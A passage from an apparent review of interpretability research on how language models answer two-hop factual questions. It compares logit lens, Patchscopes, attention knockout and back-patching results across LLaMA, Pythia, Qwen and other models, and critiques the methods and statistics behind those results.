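| Number of types, out of 52 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop above 0.8, entity substitution | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| First hop above 0.8, relation substitution | 21 | 27 | 38 |
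| Second hop above 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both hops above 0.64, entity substitution | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Both hops above 0.64, relation substitution | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The effect of model size is even clearer here. From the smallest to the largest model, the number of types with a strong first hop nearly doubles, while the number with a strong second hop halves.

The bottom two rows use a lower threshold, 0.64, because two unrelated tests that each succeed 80 percent of the time would both succeed 64 percent of the time (0.8 squared). Yang and colleagues' best-known claim, made in the abstract, is that for certain types, models use the latent route in more than 80 percent of prompts. But the count behind that claim, 12 of 52 types (23 percent), requires a joint rate of only 64 percent. For prompts about the anthem of the country with a given capital, one of their main examples, the joint rate exceeds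 80 percent only in the 13-billion-parameter model. With entity substitution, it is 68 percent in the smallest model and 66 percent in the largest.

Both hops have high rates when the bridge entity is a country. When the prompt identifies a country by its anthem and asks for the president, the first-hop rate with entity substitution is 0.97, 0.92 and 1.0 in the three models, and the second-hop rate is 0.84, 0.89 and 0.82. This agrees with the later SOCRATES results, where country questions were by far the easier of the two main groups. But this type has only 38 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by 2.6 percentage points, and choosing the best of dozens of layers can make such a small group look better than it is. The second-hop rate is also high, at 0.86, 0.81 and 0.82, across 1,122 prompts about the founder of the university a person attended, where the bridge entity is the university.

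### "Stevie" is not yet Stevie Wonder

The recall score is based on only the first token of a name, so it doesn't distinguish Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks. If the original phrase describes the United States and the replacement describes the United Kingdom, the score may not change even if the model has identified both countries correctly, because both names begin with "United".

Yang and colleagues checked the recall score with a control experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model. They cut the prompt off after the description and added a comma, giving "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition',". A natural continuation is "Stevie Wonder", since writers often put a name after a description. They then raised the recall score with the same kind of nudge as in the second-hop test. In most of the middle and later layers, this increased the probability of "Stevie" as the continuation more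 often than expected by chance. The recall score is therefore related to the model's tendency to name the person it is describing. But the control also measures only the probability of "Stevie", so it can't distinguish Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, object that the first token of a name can't distinguish the United Kingdom from the United States, so they average the probabilities of all the tokens in the name. This separates the two countries but adds other noise. The average for "United States of America" includes the probability of "of", which can be high for reasons unrelated to any country.

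Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, compares whole hidden states rather than decoding names from them. Shi records a reference state for each entity, which is the model's hidden state at the entity's name in the neutral sentence "This is about" followed by the name. Shi then takes the hidden state at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, and measures how close it is to the reference states of the correct entity and an incorrect one that the model is later taught through fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B before this training, the state at layer 24 of 28 was closer to the incorrect entity in 23 percent of the questions, and so closer to the correct one in about 77 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

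This is good evidence, from a newer model and without the logit lens, that the bridge entity influences the hidden state. Like the recall score, though, the measure is relative, so a state can be closer to France than to Japan without clearly representing France. Some of the similarity may also come from the person's name, since a French person's name is likely to evoke France whatever the question is.

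### What the lens shows at the end of the query

Yang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the end of its description. In concurrent work, Li and colleagues looked for it at t2, the last token of the whole query. Li's group applied the logit lens to every layer of LLaMA-2 7B on 1,000 two-hop items from MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-hop questions. For example, in the query "The nationality of the author of 'Misery' is", the bridge entity is Stephen King and the answer is the United States.

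On average, the readings for the bridge entity peaked in the middle layers, and the readings for the answer peaked later. This is the order one would expect if the model first identified King and then looked up his nationality. The query doesn't contain King's name, so the model can't have copied it from the text. The researchers saw the same order for the one-hop query "The nationality of Stephen King is", which does contain his name, so the model seems to process the two queries in similar stages.

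The curves can't show how strong the readings were, because Li and colleagues rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. Suppose that the bridge entity has probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.0002 in three successive layers, and the answer has 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.4. After rescaling, the two curves look like this:

| Layer | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
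| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1 |

After rescaling, both curves peak at 1, even though the answer's highest probability is 800 times the bridge entity's. The rescaled curves show at which layer each reading is strongest, but a barely detectable bridge entity would peak as high as an obvious one. Averaging also hides differences between queries. In OpenAlpaca-3B, a smaller model, the average peak was less distinct, which the researchers attribute to the bridge entity peaking at different middle layers for different queries.

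Other studies also find the intermediate step before the answer. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the middle layers of Llama-2-13B mainly represent possible intermediate answers, such as countries, before a fairly sharp shift to possible final answers, such as their capitals. The middle layers often represent several candidates at once, each with a corresponding final answer in the later layers. A decodable bridge entity may therefore be one of several candidates rather than a settled result. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that bridge entities remain decodable at the last token of multi-hop queries, while the source entity rarely is. However, it finds a less regular order in which the entities become decodable.

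The intermediate entity can be readable even when the query isn't in English. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives the example of a Korean query about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. Patchscopes decoded a hidden state from the query as "Australia". The study counts the bridge entity as decoded if its name appears anywhere in the generated text. Laver's name alone may be enough to produce "Australia", so this example doesn't show that the model was working towards the answer, Canberra.

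### What the lens shows when the answer is wrong

If the bridge entity decoded from the hidden states is a real step towards the answer, the decoding should look different when the model fails. Li and colleagues examined queries that LLaMA-2 7B got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly. They sorted common errors by the kind of wrong answer the model gave and used the logit lens to examine one example of each. The percentages below are their reported shares for each error type in 200 MQuAKE examples.

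| Type of error | Query | Model's answer (correct answer) | Reading of the bridge entity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United Kingdom or Italy (United States) | Donna Summer never stands out | 15% |
| Incomplete reasoning | Head of state of the country where ORLAN is a citizen | France (Emmanuel Macron) | France appears, but weakly | 36% |
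| Hasty answer, first kind | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Los Angeles or New York (Washington, D.C.) | United States appears only in the last layer | 14% |
| Hasty answer, second kind | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | Italy (England) | Association football appears, but weakly | 12% |

The researchers judged a reading weak by comparing it with the reading for the corresponding one-hop query, which names the bridge entity. They concluded that the model either forms no clear representation of the bridge entity or forms one too weakly or too late. They later developed a way to repair such failures by editing attention sublayers.

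Incomplete reasoning is the most common error in the table, and it is evidence about the first hop. A model that answers "France" when asked for a head of state has found the bridge entity and stopped there. But it may have treated "the country where ORLAN holds citizenship" as the whole question, so the error doesn't show that the model finds France as a step towards Macron when it answers correctly.

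Chinaglia was an Italian footballer, so "Italy" looks like a shortcut from his name to a country. To check this, Li and colleagues read the hidden states for a query about Chinaglia's home country. The readings closely matched those for the original query, as one would expect if the model had ignored the sport.

The "Work from Home" example is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. The lens doesn't show the United States until the last layer, yet the model answers with American cities. The model may have connected the song directly with those cities, or it may have identified the country earlier in a form the lens couldn't read. A missing or late reading is therefore weak evidence that the first hop failed. The percentages don't resolve this, because they count types of wrong answer, not how often each pattern appeared in the hidden states.

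## At which layers and words is each hop resolved?

Decoding can show that a hidden state contains "Lennon", but to answer a two-hop question, the model also has to identify Lennon before it finds Ono, and at a word early enough for later words to use that information. Biran and colleagues looked for this order in six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They describe a pathway in which the bridge entity, Lennon, forms in the lower layers at t1, the last token of "Imagine". Information then moves from t1 to t2, the word "is", in the middle layers, and the answer forms at t2 in the middle to upper layers.

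### Queries that need both the song and the relation

The researchers chose bridge entities with many statements in Wikidata, then paired one fact that leads to each entity with one that leads away from it. They used hand-written templates to turn the pairs into 82,020 queries. *Bridge Routing Heads* built its queries the same way and has the same number of them. The bridge entity is a person or a country in 52 percent of its queries, and mostly a film, a company or a record label in the rest. None of its bridge entities is a year, the type that models handled so badly in SOCRATES.

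To filter out shortcuts, Biran and colleagues gave each model two shortened versions of every query:

- "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" may simply be naming a well-known person.
- "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" here has probably linked her directly to the song.

They dropped a query if the model gave the right answer to either version, which removed 10 to 14 percent of the queries, depending on the model. Some shortcuts probably remain, because this filter is weaker than the one for SOCRATES and doesn't check whether the song and Ono appear together in training text. The second version is also an odd sentence, since songs don't have spouses, so a model may not use a link there that it uses in the full query.

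Biran and colleagues then formed two groups of cases for each model. In the *correct* cases, the model correctly answers both the two-hop query and "The performer of Imagine is". In the *incorrect* cases, which they used to study why two-hop answers fail, the model correctly answers both one-hop queries but not the two-hop query. The correct group has 172 to 656 cases per model, and the incorrect group has 202 to 595. They capped the number of cases for each type of bridge entity, so group sizes don't measure accuracy.

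The correct group can include two-hop queries that the model completes even though it can't complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". This is a weakness, because in those cases the model probably reached Ono some other way.

### Lennon at "Imagine", Ono at "is"

Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to t1 and t2 at every layer and recorded the first layer from which they could decode each entity. The table gives the share of correct cases in which they succeeded, followed by the average first layer.

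| Model (layers) | Bridge at t1 | Bridge at t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
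| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at t1 before either entity appears at t2, as the pathway predicts. The gap between the hops varies by model. The answer appears at t2 about nine layers after the bridge entity appears at t1 in LLaMA 2 13B, but only 3.6 layers after in LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers. Depending on the model, the answer first appears between 38 and 51 percent of the way up the layers, so "middle layers" describes its first appearance better than "upper layers."

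The percentages for the answer also show how often Patchscopes misses something. The model produces the right answer in every one of these cases, so the hidden state at t2 must encode it by the last layer. But Patchscopes fails to find it in 14 to 29 percent of cases, which Biran and colleagues attribute to the approximations involved in decoding. Patchscopes therefore probably misses some bridge entities too, but the table can't show how many because the miss rate may be different at t1.

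The average first layer is a fragile measure because a single continuation about Lennon counts as a success. If layer 2 produces one by chance, the first layer for that query is 2, whatever the next ten layers produce. *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that continuations from low layers are noisy and can name the right entity by accident. It used the same Patchscopes setup on LLaMA 3 8B with two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The bridge entity first appeared at the source token in layer 4.6 on average instead of 8.9, and the answer first appeared at the last token in layer 10.1 instead of 13.5. The order is the same, but using a different set of questions moved both estimates three or four layers earlier.

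### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

In three of the six models (LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B), the answer becomes decodable at t2, the word "is", in an earlier layer on average than the bridge entity does. In LLaMA 3 70B, the answer appears at layer 30.7 and the bridge entity at 35.2. This order is unexpected because a model that first represented Lennon at "is" and then replaced him with Ono would show the opposite.

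These averages come from different subsets of the cases. In LLaMA 3 70B, Patchscopes decoded the answer at t2 in 86 percent of cases but the bridge entity in only 46 percent, so in at least 40 percent of cases it decoded the answer there but never the bridge entity. For example, the bridge entity might appear at layer 30 and the answer at layer 34 in one query, while in another the answer appears at layer 20 and the bridge entity never appears. The average would then be layer 30 for the bridge entity and layer 27 for the answer, even though the bridge entity comes first in the only query where both appear.

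The order at t2 may also be harmless, because the model could look up Ono at t1 and pass that answer on to "is" without representing Lennon there. *Layer-Order Inversion* often decoded the answer at the source token too, at layer 5.2 on average in LLaMA 3 8B, soon after the bridge entity. This is only weak evidence that the second hop happens at "Imagine", because a continuation about Lennon could easily mention his wife.

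### How the information gets from one word to the other

Only attention can move information from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues tested this transfer with *attention knockout*, which stops one token from drawing on another in chosen layers. A softmax turns attention scores into weights, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero.

For example, suppose that at "is" one attention computation gives "Imagine" a score of 2 and gives "performer" and "spouse" scores of 0. The exponentials are 7.4, 1 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Setting the first score to minus infinity changes the weights to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so nothing from "Imagine" reaches "is" in that layer.

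The researchers blocked seven neighbouring layers at a time, since earlier work had found that such transfers are spread over several layers. If the model then stopped giving the right answer, they concluded that the blocked layers had carried critical information. They also looked for two other signs of a transfer. One was that Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at t2, and the other was that the bridge entity was the top word when they applied the logit lens to what one sublayer adds at t2. At least one of the three signs was present in 78 percent of correct cases for LLaMA 3 8B, 90 percent for LLaMA 3 70B and 97 percent for Pythia 6.9B.

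These high figures are less informative than they look because they count a case if any of three tests succeeds and don't separate out the knockout's contribution. The knockout also can't show that the information was about Lennon. In the example query, "is" comes directly after the title, so everything the model uses from the song has to pass from the title to "is". Blocking that transfer would break both a memorised link from the song to Ono and a two-hop route through Lennon.

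In LLaMA 2 7B, the average first layer is 8.9 for the bridge entity at t1, 12.8 for the transfer and 16.2 for the answer at t2, which fits the pathway well. In LLaMA 3 70B, the same averages are 27.1, 29.1 and 30.7. These span less than the seven-layer window, so the order in this model is much less certain.

Shi examined the transfer in newer models with a different kind of cut. In queries that the model answered correctly, Shi stopped all later tokens from attending to the end of the bridge entity's description, from a chosen layer upward. Llama 3 8B still answered 84 percent of these queries correctly when the cut started at layer 16 and 95 percent when it started at layer 18, so the transfer is mostly finished by then.

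Shi also tested how early the bridge entity has to be present. Shi took the hidden state for the entity's name from a neutral sentence and used it to replace the hidden state at the end of the description, one layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, this raised second-hop accuracy from 3 percent to as much as 26 percent, close to the 33 percent reached when the prompt named the entity. The accuracies are low because Shi did not first check that the model could state the second fact.

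| Model | Insertion helps most in layers | Reading ends by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2–10 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6–12 | 26 |

The benefit fades above the layers in the middle column. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity is therefore most useful if it is in place by about layer 10. This agrees with the results of Biran and colleagues, who used a quite different method and first decoded the bridge entity at layer 8.9 on average. Shi's results also suggest that the transfer is gradual, since the model keeps using the bridge entity for several more layers.

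The route through the last token of the description is important, but cutting attention from the early layers onward removed only 40 to 48 percent of the correct answers. For the rest, the model must have got what it needed elsewhere, perhaps from other words in the description or through a shortcut.

### From a decodable answer to the next word

For the last stage of the pathway, Biran and colleagues examined what each attention and MLP sublayer adds to the hidden state at t2. They applied the logit lens to each update alone and checked whether the top-ranked token was the first token of the model's answer. If it was, the sublayer was promoting that answer.

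| Correct cases | Attention update | MLP update |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 26%, layer 24.7 | 33%, layer 25.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 29%, layer 32.0 | 69%, layer 33.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 10%, layer 26.7 | 18%, layer 27.8 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 22%, layer 56.3 | 48%, layer 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 12%, layer 21.8 | 36%, layer 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 28%, layer 22.2 | 39%, layer 22.4 |

In every model, updates from MLP sublayers have the answer as their top word more often than updates from attention sublayers do. This fits the view that MLPs retrieve facts, but attention contributes too, and the researchers suggest that the models may reach the answer by several routes. In LLaMA 3 8B, neither kind of update has the answer as its top word in most cases, perhaps because many sublayers each contribute a little.

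These layers are far above those where Patchscopes first decodes the answer. In LLaMA 3 70B, the answer is first decodable at layer 30.7 on average, while the first MLP update that ranks the answer first comes at layer 68.0. The second hop is therefore resolved less than halfway up if "resolved" means that the hidden state contains enough to describe Ono, but near the top if it means that the model is about to output her name.

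### Why different methods give different layers

The same problem affects the first hop. For LLaMA 2 7B, researchers' estimates from several methods range from layer 9 to layer 31.

| Method | What it detects | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes (Biran and colleagues) | first appearance of the bridge entity at t1 | 8.9 |
| Patchscopes (Biran and colleagues) | first appearance of the bridge entity at t2 | 15.3 |
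| Swapped sublayer outputs (Li and colleagues) | where information from the one-hop query helps most at t2 | 18–19 |
| Logit lens, changed relation (Yang and colleagues) | strongest effect of the description on the bridge entity's name | 20 |
| Logit lens, changed source entity (Yang and colleagues) | the same | 31 |

Li and colleagues obtained their estimate by running the model on a two-hop query and on the one-hop query that names the bridge entity. They then copied the output of one sublayer at a time from the one-hop run into the two-hop run. The probability of the right answer rose most when they copied the output of attention sublayers in layers 18 and 19. These are the layers where the two-hop run most lacks something that the one-hop run has, but the bridge entity may first form in other layers.

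Part of the difference between layer 9 and layer 31 comes from comparing a first appearance with a peak. If the evidence for Lennon starts at layer 9, grows until layer 20 and then fades, a study could correctly report either layer, depending on whether it measures the first appearance or the peak. The layer 31 peak that Yang and colleagues report also comes from reading the model's next-word prediction, not an intermediate step.

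The rest comes from the format of the information, since Patchscopes can find Lennon in states that the logit lens can't read. At t1 in LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found that states from low layers yielded the bridge entity even though its name wasn't among the logit lens's top words. States from higher layers yielded it almost only when the researchers inserted them after the last layer, which is roughly equivalent to using the logit lens. A claim that the bridge entity forms in the "middle layers" therefore means little without the name of the method.

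Word order also affects where the model resolves the first hop. The model can identify Lennon at "Imagine" only because the relations come before the song. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the song comes first, so the model can't identify the performer until it reaches "performer".

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied this second word order in LLaMA 2 7B, using facts from Biran and colleagues' dataset. In their example, "Mozart's mother is", the answer is Maria. The hidden states at "Mozart's" are the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so they can't indicate whether the answer is Maria or Mozart's father, Leopold. In the experiment, the two names became distinguishable only at the relation word and at the end of the prompt.

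Yu and colleagues then measured how much individual neurons raise the probability of the model's prediction:

importance = log p(prediction | h + v) − log p(prediction | h)

Here h is the hidden state that enters a layer, and v is what one neuron adds to it. To find neurons that help only indirectly, they also checked which lower-layer neurons activate the important ones above. They conclude that layers 7 to 20 store general information about an entity, while layers 20 to 31 combine it with the relation to select one answer. With this word order, the model would therefore complete the first hop at "mother" in the top third of the network, leaving few layers for a second hop. But their importance score, like the logit lens, uses the output step, which favours high layers, so the difference from layer 9 can't be attributed to word order alone.

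### Attention heads that pass on the bridge entity

An attention sublayer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and each draw on their own selection of tokens. *Bridge Routing Heads* searches for the heads that pass the bridge entity on to the final answer. It tests Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each, on the same questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. It keeps only questions for which the model could recall both facts and failed on both shortened versions. Llama still answered only 35 percent of these two-hop questions correctly in English.

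Each attention head was scored by how strongly the model's error depends on it in three kinds of question. First-hop questions ask for the bridge entity, two-hop questions don't mention it, and second-hop questions state it.

score = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(second hop)

The function z rescales each head's importance so that it can be compared across the three kinds of question. A head with rescaled values of 2, 2 and 0 scores 4, while a head with values of 2, 2 and 3 scores only 1, because this second head matters even more when the prompt supplies the bridge entity.

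The researchers chose heads that ranked near the top in all five languages as candidates for a shared group. From the remaining heads, they chose the highest-scoring ones in each language as candidates for language-specific groups. They disabled each candidate by replacing its output with its average, and kept it if this made the correct answer less likely. This left 70 shared heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen.

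Language-specific heads also had to pass a Patchscopes test, in which the hidden state of the head's layer had to yield the bridge entity in at least one trial. This threshold is lenient, and requiring three successes cuts the number of Korean heads in Qwen from 87 to 49 and leaves Llama with language-specific heads only for Korean (one) and Japanese (13). The test also reads the layer's whole hidden state, so it can't show that the bridge entity came from that head. The shared heads didn't have to pass this test. The evidence that they carry the bridge entity is mainly their score, which would also be high for a head that only helps find it.

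Most of the heads in Llama are in layers 14 to 38 of 80. This range includes layer 29.1, where Biran and colleagues place the transfer in the closely related LLaMA 3 70B. In Qwen, which also has 80 layers, the heads are concentrated later, in layers 47 to 57.

Disabling all the shared heads at once lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct answer's token from about 49 percent to 6 percent on Korean questions that Llama had answered correctly. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered it only to about 46 percent. Across both models and the four languages other than English, the loss rose 39 to 89 times as much with the shared heads disabled as with random heads disabled. Random heads are an easy comparison, however, because a test had already shown that disabling each shared head lowered the probability of correct answers.

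The researchers also doubled the heads' output on questions that the model had got wrong, and the table shows the share of those answers that became correct. For the shared heads, they used only questions that the model had answered correctly in English, so it clearly had access to the facts.

| | Language-specific heads | Corrected by these | Corrected by shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 8 | 6.1% | 41.0% |
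| Llama, Chinese | 11 | 8.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama, Japanese | 31 | 10.1% | 51.7% |
| Llama, Spanish | 9 | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Qwen, Korean | 87 | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 38 | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 28 | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen, Spanish | 31 | 14.7% | 34.8% |

Amplifying random heads corrected at most 4 percent of answers in the first test. In the second, it corrected on average 10 percent for Llama and 5 percent for Qwen. The two columns of results can't be compared directly, because the second test uses an easier selection of questions. For Chinese in Qwen, this selection contains only 79 questions, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 22.5 to 42.6 percent.

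Llama depends more on the shared heads and Qwen more on language-specific ones. The language-specific groups hardly overlap, which *Bridge Routing Heads* interprets as separate circuits for different languages. Some of this separation comes from the method, because the researchers had already excluded the heads that ranked highly in all five languages. The number of heads is a poor guide to their importance, since disabling Qwen's 38 Chinese heads raised the loss more than disabling its 87 Korean heads.

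Doubling the output of the shared heads on questions that the models had answered correctly lowered accuracy from 100 percent to 89.5 percent in Llama and 87.3 percent in Qwen. The corrections don't prove that these heads had been too weak, because their outputs were almost equally large in successful and failed runs, to within about 1 percent. The outputs may instead have pointed in the wrong direction, and doubling them may have helped for some other reason.

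## Do failures happen because the second hop starts too late?

A model can complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" and still fail to name Yoko Ono when it has to combine the two facts. Biran and colleagues propose that in such cases the model identifies Lennon, but in a layer so high that the layers above can no longer retrieve his wife. Later experiments suggest that this explains some failures, but in others the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) appears about as early as it does in successful answers.

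### The argument

The explanation has two premises. The second hop can't begin until the model has identified Lennon, and the model can retrieve some facts only in particular layers.

Suppose the model can retrieve Lennon's spouse only in layers 5 to 12. It can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" because his name is available from the first layer. But if it doesn't identify him until layer 15 when processing the two-hop query, it will fail even though it has stored both facts.

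The architecture doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the upper layers may have learned the marriage too. Biran and colleagues also mention that the model may run out of layers before it finishes, or may pass information to the last token before the first hop is complete.

If failures happen because the second hop starts too late, the bridge entity should appear in later layers in failed queries than in successful ones. Feeding a hidden state from a late layer back into the lower layers should also repair some failures.

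### Does the bridge entity appear later in failed queries?

To test the first prediction, Biran and colleagues repeated their Patchscopes and transfer measurements on queries that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. Each table cell gives the average first layer for correct cases, then for failed ones.

| Model (layers) | Bridge at t1 | Transfer to t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
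| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

The bridge entity appears later in the failed cases of four models. The clearest difference is in LLaMA 3 8B, where it first appears at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9. This delay could matter, because Shi found that inserting the bridge entity into this model helped most up to about layer 10. But the difference in LLaMA 2 7B is only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appears slightly earlier in the failed cases. A late first hop at t1 therefore can't be the general explanation.

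These averages cover only the queries in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity, which it did in 41 to 78 percent of the failed cases. The correct and failed groups also contain different queries. If failed queries more often involve obscure songs, the model may have learned less about the performers and their families. That could make it both identify the performer later and answer incorrectly, without the delay causing the error.

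The transfer column points to the second of the related possibilities. In five of the six models, information moves from t1 to t2 earlier in failed cases. In LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, the average transfer comes before the average first appearance of the bridge entity, as if information had moved from "Imagine" to "is" before the model had identified the performer. However, the researchers used a looser test for failed cases. For correct answers, blocking attention had to make the model lose the right answer, while for failed ones any change in the generated text counted. Wrong answers may change more easily, so the test itself could explain why transfer appears earlier in failed cases.

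Patchscopes decoded the *correct* answer at t2 in 33 to 65 percent of failed cases, depending on the model, which seems to contradict the idea that the upper layers lack the second fact. The hidden state at "is" may have contained Ono even though the model gave another name. But it may have contained only Lennon, and the lower layers of the second run may have supplied his wife's name.

### Back-patching

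The researchers tested the second prediction with back-patching, which returns a hidden state to a lower layer. With layer numbers chosen for illustration, it works as follows on the Imagine query:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state of "is" after layer 20.
2. Run the same query again, but replace the hidden state of "is" after layer 8 with the saved one.
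3. Let the model continue from layer 9 and generate its answer, choosing the most probable token at each step.

If the state from layer 20 represents Lennon, layers 9 to 20 now run a second time with that representation as input. On the first run, they may have had only an unfinished representation of "the performer of Imagine". The model needs no extra training, and the researcher doesn't need to know the bridge entity.

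Biran and colleagues did this separately at t1 and t2. The table shows the share of failed queries for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The last column gives the number of pairs in which the target layer is lower than the source layer.

| Model | Back-patching t1 | Back-patching t2 | Possible layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 780 |
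| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 630 |

In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at t1 worked most often when the saved state came from a lower layer, and almost never when the researchers inserted it into a high one. The researchers suggest these patches give the model another chance to complete the first hop. At t2, patches worked best when they moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, which could help with the second hop.

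The results at t2 are therefore the better evidence for the original explanation. But even a successful patch at t2 doesn't show what the model had been missing. Patching gives the model both more layers of processing and access to the lower layers, so it may have worked because the upper layers lacked the fact or because the model needed more steps.

### What a 66 percent success rate means

A query counts toward the 66 percent success rate if at least one patch produces the correct answer, so the rate is not the share of patches that worked. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the target layer is below the source layer. If one pair produced "Yoko Ono" and the other 495 produced wrong answers, the query would count as a success.

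A simple calculation shows how much repeated attempts can matter. If each patch had the same small probability *q* of giving the right answer by luck, and the patches were independent, the probability of at least one success in *N* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 496 independent attempts succeeds is 39 percent, the same as the rounded rate for LLaMA 3 8B at t1. With 3,160 attempts, it is 96 percent. This calculation exaggerates the role of luck because real patches are not independent. Moving a state from layer 20 probably has a similar effect to moving one from layer 21. The number of attempts also doesn't explain the differences between models. Pythia 6.9B has the highest success rate at t1 with only 496 attempts, while LLaMA 2 13B has the lowest with 780.

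Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept all the originally correct answers correct. This result uses the same way of counting, so it means only that each answer survived patching between at least one pair of layers. Because a patch between neighbouring layers may change very little, the result doesn't show that back-patching is harmless in general.

Researchers could test how often arbitrary patches succeed by saving a hidden state from an unrelated query, such as one about a country's capital, and inserting it into the Imagine query at all the same layer pairs. If at least one pair still produced the correct answer, such as "Yoko Ono," in 30 percent of failed queries, most of the successes would not depend on the content of the saved state. Researchers could also choose one layer pair using one set of queries and test it on another set, which would remove the advantage of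 trying hundreds of pairs on each query. Biran and colleagues report neither control.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) saves the hidden state of each token in a model's written reasoning. It inserts each state, at the same layer, at the end of a prompt that asks for only the answer, then labels the state by whether the model now answers correctly. This doesn't replicate back-patching, because the states aren't moved to lower layers. But labelling each back-patch in the same way would show whether a query succeeds with most layer pairs or only one.

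Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, because only some pairs of layers give the right answer and a user wouldn't know which to choose. They also expect a chain of thought to work far better if the only goal is to answer multi-hop questions correctly.

### How much remains when the layers are fixed?

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the idea into a usable method for LLaMA 2 7B. They always moved hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 and trained a classifier to choose which tokens to patch. Accuracy on two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset rose from 18.45 to 23.63 percent, compared with 27.44 percent with chain-of-thought prompting.

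The gain equals about 6 percent of the questions the model had failed. Biran and colleagues found a successful patch for 41 to 42 percent of failed queries in the same model, but they could use any pair of layers. The comparison is rough because Jan and colleagues used a different dataset and did not restrict it to questions whose individual facts the model knew. Their classifier also selected nearly every token for patching, so the method came close to replacing layer 8 with layer 15 for the entire prompt.

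*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one task, the model sees a photograph of an athlete and has to name their sport. It must first recognise the athlete and then recall their sport, much as a text model must identify Lennon before naming his wife.

Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the image tokens in three models, using the layers that worked best for each model and task. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five tasks, which closed about 32 percent of the gap between questions with images and equivalent questions in text. The gains were much smaller for factual recall, at 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 2.4 for Pixtral-12B and 1.8 for Gemma-3-12B. Even these gains may be slightly inflated, because choosing the best of hundreds of settings favours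 those that scored well by chance.

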